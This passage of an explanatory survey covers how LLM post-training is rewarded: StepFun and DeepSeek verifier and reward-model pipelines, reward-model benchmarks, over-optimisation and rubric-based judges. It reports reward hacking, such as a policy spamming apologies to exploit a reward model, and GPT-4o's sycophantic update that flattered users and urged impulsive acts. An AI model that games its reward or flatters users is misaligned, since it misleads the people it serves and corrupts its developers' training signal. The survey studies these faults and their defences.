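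*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey later updated to cover DeepSeek-R1, gives another reason for the order. According to the survey, preference rewards became feasible only after the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid. Both reasons could be true. The DeepSeek team observed reward hacking directly, but testing the survey's explanation would require a run with the stages reversed. Yin and colleagues tried both orders on a small model and found no consistent advantage for either.

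### How Step 3.5 Flash chooses a scorer

StepFun divides the work more finely in Step 3.5 Flash, the 196-billion-parameter model whose science verifier came up earlier.

| Kind of prompt | What scores the response |
|---|---|
| Logic, instruction following | Rule-based checkers |
| Code | Test cases, with a "soft" reward that presumably gives partial credit |
| Math and science with a reference answer | gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI |
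| Open-ended requests | A generative reward model that compares the response with a fixed reference response |
| Search tasks | A language model that scores how well the entities in the answer match |
| Research reports | An LLM judge with a rubric |

The rules for instruction following make up for the weakness that Bhaskar and colleagues found in their reward model. StepFun deletes prompts from its verifiable set if they have an open-ended requirement and no unique final answer.

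For math and science, StepFun prompts gpt-oss-120b to compare the final answer with the reference and mark the response wrong if they don't match. If they match, the model also checks the working and marks the response wrong if it finds an error or contradiction. A lucky guess that would pass an answer-matching rule can therefore fail.

The order of these checks limits the harm from mistakes. Judges often miss flawed reasoning by strong models, but here a missed flaw only lets through a response that an answer-matching rule would have accepted anyway. A persuasive derivation can't get a wrong answer accepted unless the verifier also misreads the answer. If the verifier is too strict about the reasoning, the resulting false negatives usually slow training rather than ruin it.

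### Scoring against a fixed reference response

Open-ended requests also come with a reference in this system, but it is a response to compare against rather than a correct answer. For Maria's card, it might be a decent card written in advance. The reward model compares that card with the policy's card, reasons about them, and outputs a confidence score for the policy's card being better. StepFun converts this score into a win rate with the Bradley-Terry model and uses the win rate as the reward.

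StepFun subtracts a length penalty from the confidence score. If that score works like the difference in scores in the earlier Bradley-Terry formula, a score of 1 becomes a win rate of 0.73. A penalty of 0.5 would cut the score to 0.5, lowering the reward for a long-winded card from 0.73 to 0.62.

StepFun saves computation by comparing each response with a fixed opponent. It samples eight responses to each open-ended prompt, so this takes eight comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair.

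The win rate also levels off as the policy improves. Raising the score from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the reward, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.01. Because the reward never exceeds 1, a policy can gain only so much by fooling the reward model. But a policy that has overtaken the reference also earns little extra reward for improving further. GRPO would enlarge these small gaps by dividing them by the rewards' standard deviation. StepFun's algorithm instead uses a separate network to estimate the expected reward, as PPO does, so the gaps stay small. A developer could widen them again by choosing a stronger reference.

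StepFun gives zero reward to responses with fabricated citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent language, however well they compare with other responses. The penalty for overconfidence discourages the habit of guessing that pass/fail rewards can teach, but it applies to open-ended requests, not to the math problems where the habit may form.

### Training a reward model that reasons

StepFun builds the generative reward model from its own fine-tuned language model. It fine-tunes that model further on judging prompts, then trains it with reinforcement learning on pairs of responses with a known preference. The loss resembles the one for an ordinary reward model, so the model receives a higher reward when it assigns a higher probability to the preferred response winning.

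So the judge can make the right choice for a bad reason. Suppose it picks the card that offers to cover Maria's shifts, but gives the card's length as the reason. The choice still earns full reward, so training reinforces a preference for longer cards. StepFun therefore adds a second model, MetaRM, which reads the judge's reasoning and lowers the judge's reward when that reasoning is spurious.

In a test on an internal model over 200 training steps, policies trained with the MetaRM version scored 0.5% to 3% higher on every benchmark than policies trained with the plain version. Improvement on every benchmark is encouraging, but a 0.5% gain on any single benchmark could be chance.

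Research reports go to a different judge, which marks each item in a rubric as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. StepFun found that the "partially satisfied" mark often did not match experts' preferences, so it converts the three marks into two reward values. It reports that this gave clearer signals and faster learning.

Open-ended requests are a substantial part of this pipeline, and training on them starts before the final stage. StepFun starts with one fine-tuned model and uses reinforcement learning to train several experts from it, including experts in math, code, tool use and human preference. The experts write responses, StepFun filters out bad ones, and a single student model learns to imitate the rest. The student then goes through further reinforcement learning. In each round of sampling, StepFun uses 256 reasoning prompts with 16 responses each and 512 preference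 prompts with eight each, so both kinds get 4,096 responses.

### How STEP3-VL-10B sorts its prompts

Another StepFun team used a similar system for a much smaller model that takes images as well as text. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) divides tasks into verifiable and non-verifiable ones, depending on whether they have a ground truth.

To test whether problems were verifiable, the team had gpt-oss-120b check each prompt four times and kept only those on which all four checks agreed. It also had the model attempt each problem 24 times and dropped those that it always or never solved. For the non-verifiable set, the team searched open collections of chatbot requests and its own prompts for requests with no definite answer.

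Some verifiers in this pipeline return a graded score instead of pass or fail. When the policy has to draw a box around an object in an image, a program can divide the area where its box overlaps the correct one by the total area the two boxes cover. If both boxes are 10 by 10 and one sits 5 units directly to the right of the other, they overlap in an area of 50 and cover 150, so the score is 0.33. The reward can rise gradually as the box gets closer, which gives the policy something to learn from even when no attempt is fully correct.

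For image questions with a reference answer, gpt-oss-120b compares the response with that answer. The team prefers it to string matching and Math-Verify-style rules because it recognises equivalent answers in different notation, handles imperfect references better and makes training more stable. Like the verifier in Step 3.5 Flash, it also penalises correct answers based on flawed reasoning.

A generative reward model compares each open-ended response with one from a more capable teacher model and writes out its reasoning before giving a score. The team adds penalties for fabricated links, unjustified certainty and answering in the wrong language, partly to reduce reward hacking.

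Reinforcement learning then runs in three stages:

| Stage | Reward | Iterations | Responses per iteration | Total responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Verifiers | 600 | 8,192 | 4.9 million |
| Open-ended requests | Generative reward model and penalties | 300 | 4,096 | 1.2 million |
| Parallel reasoning | Verifiers | 500 | 1,024 | 0.5 million |

In the last stage, the policy reads 16 to 24 earlier attempts at a problem and combines them into one answer. The reward model scores about 18% of all the responses. The policy, a 10-billion-parameter model, received about six times as many reward-model scores as DeepSeek-R1 could have received in its final 400 steps.

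STEP3-VL-10B's training ends with verifiers, as in *Tulu 3*, whereas DeepSeek-R1's ended with a mixture of verifiers and reward models. STEP3-VL-10B scored 58.6 on the second version of Arena-Hard, compared with 47.3 for Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a model of similar size. Ending with verifiers is therefore compatible with good open-ended answers, but the two models differ in too many ways to attribute the higher score to the order of the training stages.

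### DeepSeek-V4: the policy as its own judge

DeepSeek dropped the separate reward model in its next major version. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company reports that it still uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it no longer trains a network to output a score, which it says would require extensive human annotation. Instead, it writes rubric-guided training data and has a generative reward model evaluate the responses.

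The policy itself serves as that generative reward model. DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to train the same network to write responses and to judge them, both at the same time. Improvements in reasoning should then carry over to judging, so the judge doesn't fall behind as the policy gets stronger. A frozen judge tends to fall behind because judges miss more errors when the solver is stronger.

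The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) already described using DeepSeek-V3's own votes as feedback on open-ended questions. The model scored 87.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether a judge prefers the better of two responses. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored about the same, at 86.7. Taking the majority of six votes raised DeepSeek-V3's score to 89.6. The scalar model in DeepSeek-R1 then learned from DeepSeek-V3's judgments. In all three generations, a DeepSeek model has judged open-ended responses, and only the way those judgments become rewards has changed.

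DeepSeek-V4's training still uses human annotation, but less of it. DeepSeek says the method does better with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations", because the model generalises from them. Training a judge requires some judgments known to be right, and these annotations presumably supply them.

DeepSeek gives no measurements with its claim that the scoring is highly robust, and there are reasons to want some. A network that misses a mistake while writing may well miss it again while judging. The Qwen3 8B policy that graded itself in the study by Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues got worse, though they didn't train the judge as DeepSeek does. If DeepSeek's labelled set is small, the judge could also become too lenient on a kind of request the set doesn't cover, without being corrected.

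### Merging specialists without a reward

*DeepSeek-V4* also drops the reinforcement learning stage that mixed several kinds of task in its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2. The company instead trains separate specialists with GRPO, each on its own kind of prompt and reward, and then combines what they learned by having one student learn from more than ten of them.

This last step, called on-policy distillation, uses no verifier and no reward model. The student writes a response, and at each token DeepSeek compares the student's probabilities with those of the specialists. Training minimises

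$$\sum_{i} w_i \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$, $w_i$ is the weight given to that specialist, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, the same measure of distance that appears in the RLHF penalty.

Suppose the student is writing Maria's card and gives the next word a 50% chance of being "sorry" and a 50% chance of being "saddened". The writing specialist's probabilities are 80% and 20%. The divergence is

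$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.8} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.2} \approx 0.22$$

and it falls to zero once the student matches the specialist. The student gets a correction like this at every token, whereas a verifier or reward model usually gives one score for the whole response.

Earlier work often used only the word the student picked. In this example the signal would be +0.47 for "sorry" and −0.92 for "saddened", which average to the right value but vary from sample to sample. DeepSeek uses the probabilities of every possible token because that makes training more stable, though it requires more complicated engineering.

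The final step of this design has no judge, so the student can't raise its reward by fooling one. But if the writing specialist learned to exploit its reward model, its probabilities will favour the exploit, and the student will copy them. Each specialist also has its own training budget, so adding math problems doesn't reduce the number of chat requests, the way it did when Yin and colleagues split 5,000 prompts between the two. However, the design requires training more than ten models to get one.

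### The four pipelines compared

| Model | Date | Math and code | Science answers | Open-ended requests | Safety | Order of stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Rules and tests | Rules | Scalar preference reward model | Separate safety reward model | Fine-tuning; rules; fine-tuning; rules, with reward models for the last 400 steps |
| STEP3-VL-10B | 2026 | Model-based verifier for math | Model-based verifier | Generative reward model, compared with a teacher's response | Penalties for fabricated links and overconfidence | Fine-tuning; verifiers; reward model; verifiers |
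| Step 3.5 Flash | 2026 | Tests for code, model-based verifier for math | Model-based verifier | Generative reward model, compared with a fixed response; rubric judge for research reports | Zero reward for fabricated citations and overconfidence | Fine-tuning; separate experts; imitation by one student; further reinforcement learning |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | Rules and tests | Rules if easy to verify | The policy itself, as a generative reward model guided by rubrics | No separate category | Separate specialists; on-policy distillation |

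Only DeepSeek-R1's reward system has a model devoted to safety. The penalties in the two StepFun systems address honesty more than harm, and a response without false citations can still be harmful.

The label "RLHF" doesn't make clear how much these systems still rely on human comparisons. DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness reward model was not trained directly on human choices. DeepSeek-V4 uses a small number of human annotations, which may not be comparisons. StepFun trains its reward model on "curated pairwise preference data", which could come from people or models. The STEP3-VL-10B paper calls the middle training stage RLHF, but the reference responses come from the team's own strongest models. InstructGPT's reward model, by contrast, learned from rankings by hired contractors.

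The move to generative reward models also has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. StepFun's two reward ablations compare MetaRM with a plain judge and a model-based verifier with Math-Verify. Neither removes the open-ended reward or replaces the generative model with a scalar one. The small controlled experiments by Yin and colleagues and by Bhaskar and colleagues are better evidence than any of these large systems of what happens when a policy trains with verifiers alone.

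### What this leaves open about closed models

Two companies are too few to represent the whole field, and their agreement isn't fully independent. StepFun compares its systems with DeepSeek's and notes that its two-phase process of training experts and merging them resembles earlier work.

These pipelines also don't show how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google train their models. In 2022, before verifiers came into wide use, OpenAI described InstructGPT's reward model in detail, including how often its labellers agreed. Its 2026 audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro examine tests for finished models, so they don't reveal which rewards were used to train those models. A company with many annotators, or with millions of users rating responses, might have good reason to keep the kind of scalar reward model that DeepSeek has abandoned.

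## How far can a reward model be trusted on open-ended preferences?

A preference reward model can usually pick the better of a few ordinary responses, and training on its scores improves a policy for a while. If training goes on too long, the policy learns to produce responses that the reward model overrates, and real quality falls. Benchmarks only partly predict which reward models will train good policies, and a fix for one known bias can make another worse.

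### How often do people agree?

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time in 2022, and that disagreement limits how well any model can predict one labeller's choice. Suppose a share $q$ of labellers picks the more popular response in every pair. Two labellers then agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

which is 0.73 when $q$ is about 0.84. A model that always picked the more popular response would match a labeller's choice 84% of the time. But 73% agreement could also mean that labellers are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. In that case no model could match more than 73% of their choices. For any other mix of easy and divisive pairs, the ceiling lies between these two figures.

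Models score in a similar range on newer data. *R-Align* (2026), a paper on generative reward models, found that their accuracy levelled off between 73% and 76% on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences. This doesn't prove that the models have reached the highest accuracy possible on that dataset, because it doesn't show how often people agree with each other.

Disagreement between people is one limit, but models also misjudge pairs on which people agree. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* tests judgments of text and images, using only pairs on which human experts strongly agree. People score above 90% on these pairs, but top LLM judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 66% to 75%.

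Training can also turn a small majority into near uniformity. If training fully maximises the RLHF objective, the policy ends up with the probabilities

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose 60% of labellers prefer a condolence card that says "he is in a better place" to one that doesn't. The Bradley-Terry model converts that split into a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With a KL coefficient of $\beta = 0.1$, fully optimizing the policy against these scores multiplies the odds of the first card by about 58. A policy that wrote the two cards equally often before training would then write the first one 98% of the time, although 40% of labellers prefer the other.

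### What the benchmarks measure

To test a reward model, researchers collect responses whose quality they already know and count how often the model gives the best one the highest score. RewardBench, the first popular benchmark of this kind, used pairs of responses, so guessing scores 50%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench* page now lists it as saturated, meaning top models score too high for it to separate them. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that some of its prompts had also leaked into training data, and the developers of the widely used Skywork preference data had to remove 4,957 pairs that overlapped with them.

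Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, introduced a harder successor with 1,865 prompts. About 70% are real user requests that earlier benchmarks had not used. Most prompts come with one good response and three bad ones, so guessing scores only 25%. The benchmark has six categories:

- Factuality: spotting responses with false statements.
- Precise instructions: spotting responses that break a rule such as "answer without the letter u".
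- Math: finding the correct solution.
- Safety: telling when a model should refuse a request and when it should comply.
- Focus: spotting responses that drift from the question.
- Ties: handling questions with several correct answers. If the request is to name a colour of the rainbow, the reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong one without strongly favouring red over green.

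The table gives the paper's scores for four models, all from 2025 or earlier. Skywork-Reward-V2 had the highest average of all.

| Model | Average | Factuality | Precise instructions | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (reward model) | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (LLM judge) | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
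| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (reward model) | 76.5 | 74.1 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 96.4 | 90.3 | 86.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 (LLM judge) | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |

An 8-billion-parameter reward model beat much larger general models on average, though Gemini was clearly better at math. All four models did worst on precise instructions, the category that a program can check most easily. This fits the drop in instruction following that Bhaskar and colleagues saw after training with a reward model.

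INF-ORM scored 95.0 on the first RewardBench, 18.5 points higher than on the second. Part of the drop comes from the change in format. A model that ranks the good response above any single bad one 95% of the time would rank it above all three bad ones only 86% of the time if the comparisons were independent, because 0.95³ is about 0.86. The rest of the drop presumably comes from harder and less familiar prompts.

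Several benchmarks cover what RewardBench 2 leaves out. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow the preferences of particular users, *RMGAP* (2026) tests preferences for styles such as formal or concise writing, and *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) covers long research reports. *EnGRICH* (2026), a paper on training reward models with human critiques, still reports results on five of RewardBench 2's six categories, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page lists the benchmark as not yet saturated.

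### Does a high score lead to a good policy?

A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 predicts well how useful the model is for choosing among finished responses, but predicts its usefulness for training much less well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven tests. The models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their picks. But six of the seven tests have answers or instructions that a program can check, so this result is weak evidence about open-ended requests.

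Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised it to about 60, so a higher score in that range brought no clear benefit. Some of the top scorers did much worse. The policy gained far less when the reward model was built on a different base model from the policy's, or was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. They therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the top-ranked one.

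Other studies also find a weak link between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the trained policy. *R-Align* reports a correlation of 0.382 for RewardBench 2 and 0.366 for HelpSteer3. The HelpSteer3 correlation rose to 0.947 with a stricter score that also depends on whether the judge's reasoning is sound. The paper proposed that score itself, so it needs independent testing. *Personalized RewardBench* reports a rank correlation of 0.37 between its scores and PPO results, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two alternatives. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation for the original RewardBench among the top models.

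One reason is that a benchmark uses a fixed set of responses, while training changes the responses the reward model has to score. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show mathematically that this matters even if the benchmark's labels are perfect. They construct four starting policies for one reward model and correct one of its biases. The benchmark results are identical in all four cases, but the correction improves only two of the trained policies.

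### Preferences for length, lists and agreement

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured several biases by comparing pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature. For example, both responses in one pair said that exercise strengthens the heart and muscles, but one was about four times as long. They used 100 questions for each feature and asked three people to judge each pair. They tested four reward models, all trained on the Skywork data, and three LLM judges.

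- **Length:** The models chose the padded response 60.1% of the time.
- **Lists:** The models chose the response with a list 89.5% of the time. People liked the lists about as much, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs.
- **Agreement with the user:** LLM judges chose the flattering response about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models chose it less often than people did, but they still disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of pairs.
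- **Jargon and vagueness:** The reward models disagreed with the majority on more than half of these pairs, so a coin toss would have done at least as well.

The reward models' preference for lists thus mostly matched human taste, at least on these questions. Jargon is a better example of distortion. When only one of two responses in the training data contained jargon, that response was labelled the better one 54.4% of the time, and the reward models seem to have exaggerated this small imbalance. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

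The test exaggerated each feature on purpose, so these percentages don't show how often the biases determine which natural response scores higher. In training, however, the policy can learn to exaggerate the same features.

### Quality rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people continually rate a changing policy would have cost too much, so they replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score as true quality. They used its choices to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then trained policies to maximise the smaller models' scores.

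The smaller model's score kept rising, while true quality rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, true quality followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta_{\text{RL}} \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

Here $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point $\pi_{\text{init}}$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ are constants fitted to the data. $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at

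$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta_{\text{RL}} - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta_{\text{RL}}\, d^*$$

The table uses invented constants, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta_{\text{RL}} = 0.4$.

| KL divergence from the start | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 (peak) |
| 80 | 8.9 | 1.11 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |

By a KL divergence of 148, further training has undone all of the earlier gain. Under the formula, this point is always at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at which the gain peaks.

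Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak quality that policies reached in training. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size learned almost nothing. Larger policies gained less from training than smaller ones, but their quality peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy.

Random errors in the scores can't explain the decline in true quality. If each score is the true quality plus independent noise, and the two have equal variance, then on average half of any gain in the score is real, and under Gao and colleagues' assumptions about the noise, true quality never falls. A decline requires the reward model to make mistakes that become more common as the policy optimises, much like those caused by the trigger words that Egashira and colleagues planted in a math checker.

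The problem may be worse in practice than this experiment suggests. The simulated labeller's labels never contradicted each other, and it had the same architecture as the reward models trained on them, so the labeller and the models may have missed some of the same things.

Later work has found the same rise and fall in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same pattern when a rubric supplied the reward. On medical questions, the score on a separate, stricter test peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training reward climbed to 72%.

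*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy learned to exploit this and kept producing apologies until training collapsed.

### How GPT-4o became a flatterer

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

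OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including signals for whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

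Adding a new reward signal can make training favour flattery even if the old signal doesn't change. Suppose, hypothetically, that a candid reply gets 0.7 from the primary signal and 0.5 from thumbs ratings, while a flattering reply gets 0.6 and 0.8. If thumbs ratings make up a quarter of the reward, both replies get 0.65. If they make up more than a quarter, training favours the flattering reply.

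OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem, and none of them measured sycophancy. The model did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. The user trial was very unlikely to catch the fault because, like the new reward, it largely measured whether users were pleased.

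The update reached users on 24 and 25 April. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt, which reduced the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and this took about 24 hours. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no measurements, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from the thumbs ratings. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all.

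### Which defences work?

Developers use several defences, which address different faults.

| Defence | Fault it addresses | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | The policy moves to text on which scores are unreliable | Charges the policy for moving away from its starting point |
| Short runs | Quality falls after a peak | Stops training early |
| Style control | The reward model overrates a known feature, such as length | Subtracts points for the feature, or retrains the reward model on counterexamples |
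| Ensembles | One reward model has its own peculiar mistakes | Combines the scores of several |
| Fresh comparisons | The reward model has never seen the policy's new responses | Retrains the reward model on labels for current responses |

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty worked no better than stopping training early in their experiments. True quality depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and the penalty made the policy stop moving sooner. They warn that other training settings might give a different result.

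Developers avoid the worst of the decline by keeping runs short. DeepSeek-R1 used preference rewards for only 400 steps, and *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, released the model from iteration 29 of its RLHF run. It is hard to know when to stop because the reward model's score keeps rising after quality peaks, so the developer needs another measure of quality, such as new human ratings.

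Style control has the most worrying side effects. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model with the highest average score on RewardBench 2. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens and ran each setting four times. As the penalty rose from 0 to 8, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, also fell, from 56% to 41%, while the model's expressed confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84. RLHF without the penalty had changed neither accuracy nor confidence.

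A likely reason is that hedging takes words. A policy can shorten "It was probably 1912, though I'm not certain" to "It was 1912", and the reward model may score the confident version higher. Correcting the length bias therefore pushed the policy towards overconfidence. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have missed the problem. *Rufus-Air* also uses a penalty proportional to response length.

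Retraining on counterexamples looks gentler, but the evidence is incomplete. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on pairs in which the response with the unwanted feature was labelled as worse. Average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores hardly changed. Disagreement fell most for vagueness, by 22.8 points, but rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery and from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists. They didn't train a policy with the corrected reward models, so the study doesn't show whether the improvement would last under optimisation.

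Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published fixes for reward bias, and none came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without shifting the problem elsewhere. This doesn't prove that the fixes fail, and twelve did report that the trained policies improved. But five showed quality falling in at least one setting, and for two of those the drop appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested them.

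Ensembles of reward models help only partly. An exploit has to raise the combined score, so the policy gains less from a mistake that only one model makes. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) concludes from earlier work that ensembles handle unfamiliar text better but still have blind spots that a policy can exploit. One reason may be shared training data. INF-ORM, for example, was trained on a relabelled version of the Skywork data, so combining it with a Skywork model would not cancel errors that both learned from that data. *PIRA* (2025) adds that many such defences are too complex to use easily.

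Reward models designed to resist hacking can also become less reliable during training. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports a retest of one such model, InfoRM, in which the gap between its scores and true quality widened. The paper promotes a rival method, so this result also needs an independent check.

Fresh comparisons address the cause of over-optimisation most directly, because they train the reward model on the responses that the policy now writes. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Wolf and colleagues found that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation, but with smaller gains each round. Each round also requires new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) avoids the need for new labels by reusing the old comparisons and giving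 more weight to those whose responses resemble the policy's current ones. In its experiments, this method reached a higher final reward than standard PPO, which stopped improving early. However, reweighting can't help with kinds of responses that are missing from the old comparisons.

### Is the preferred answer the better one?

Most of these defences are meant to bring the reward model's scores closer to what people choose, which doesn't help when people choose badly. Someone who asks a medical question because they don't know the answer may well prefer a confident wrong reply to a cautious correct one. The users who tried the GPT-4o update liked it. A reward model that predicted their ratings more accurately would have rewarded flattery more consistently, so more data of the same kind would not have fixed the problem.

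Developers can make a reward model more trustworthy by deciding whose preferences to collect and what those people know when they choose. When expert testers said that GPT-4o felt off, their opinion was a better guide than users' ratings. Developers can also ask specialists to judge medical answers, give raters time to check claims, and use a verifier for facts that have a reference answer. For some requests, a preference is the closest available measure of benefit. The quality of a condolence card depends largely on how the recipient feels when reading it, although the person who rates the card in ChatGPT is the sender.

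This reply is weaker for personal advice, where the harm may take months to appear and the person may never connect it to the conversation. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction would help if users later regret following bad advice, but not if they remain satisfied with advice that left them worse off.

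## Can rubrics and prompted judges take the place of reward models?

Rubrics and prompted judges can replace reward models for requests where somebody can list most of what a good response needs. In direct comparisons, policies trained on rubric scores tend to follow detailed instructions better than policies trained on a preference reward model, but they do slightly worse on general chat tests. A policy can still hack the reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes and whatever the rubric leaves out. The judge is also a learned model that scores responses, so it is largely a reward model in another form.

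### The argument for rubrics

A preference reward model outputs a number without a reason. If it overrates jargon, the developer has to collect new comparisons or retrain it. A rubric is a list that anyone can read, and the developer can fix it by editing a line. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) present rubrics as a middle ground between verifiers and preference reward models. They criticize preference reward models for learning superficial features and needing large numbers of comparisons. They also point out that RLVR is a special case of a rubric, one whose only criterion is whether the answer is correct.

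On this view, a developer can write criteria for any request, have an LLM judge score responses against them, and skip the preference reward model. Rubrics might also help where a verifier exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes math rubrics that penalise spurious reasoning steps, which answer matching ignores.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

The judge decides whether each criterion holds, and a formula combines the results. Criteria that describe faults get negative weights. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward as

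$$r = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. A response gains by meeting the positive criteria and by avoiding the faults. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

The next table applies four invented criteria to the three cards for Maria.

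| Criterion | Weight | Card that offers to cover shifts | Formal card | Card about the laugh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expresses sympathy over her father's death | +5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Offers practical help | +3 | Yes | No | No |
| Stays under 80 words | +1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claims to have known her father | −3 | No | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 12/12 = 1.00 | 9/12 = 0.75 | 6/12 = 0.50 |

If these cards formed a GRPO group, their advantages would be +1.22, 0 and −1.22, so the rubric separates cards that simple rules couldn't. The result still depends on how the judge reads each card. This judge counts "The world is darker without him" as sympathy, but another might not.

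Gunjal and colleagues also tested a version in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than adding up fixed weights.

### Rubrics against a judge with no rubric

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Other OpenAI models wrote a separate rubric for each question from its reference answer, with 7.5 criteria on average. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. Its rubric gives the highest weights to using the right formula and to recommending about 150 milliequivalents. Both come from the reference answer, so much of this rubric checks whether a response matches that answer.

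In one experiment, the team trained on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark that grades medical answers against rubrics written by physicians, and tested on 1,000 others.

| What guided the judge during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the prompt | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A physician's rubric | 34.8% |
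| A model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

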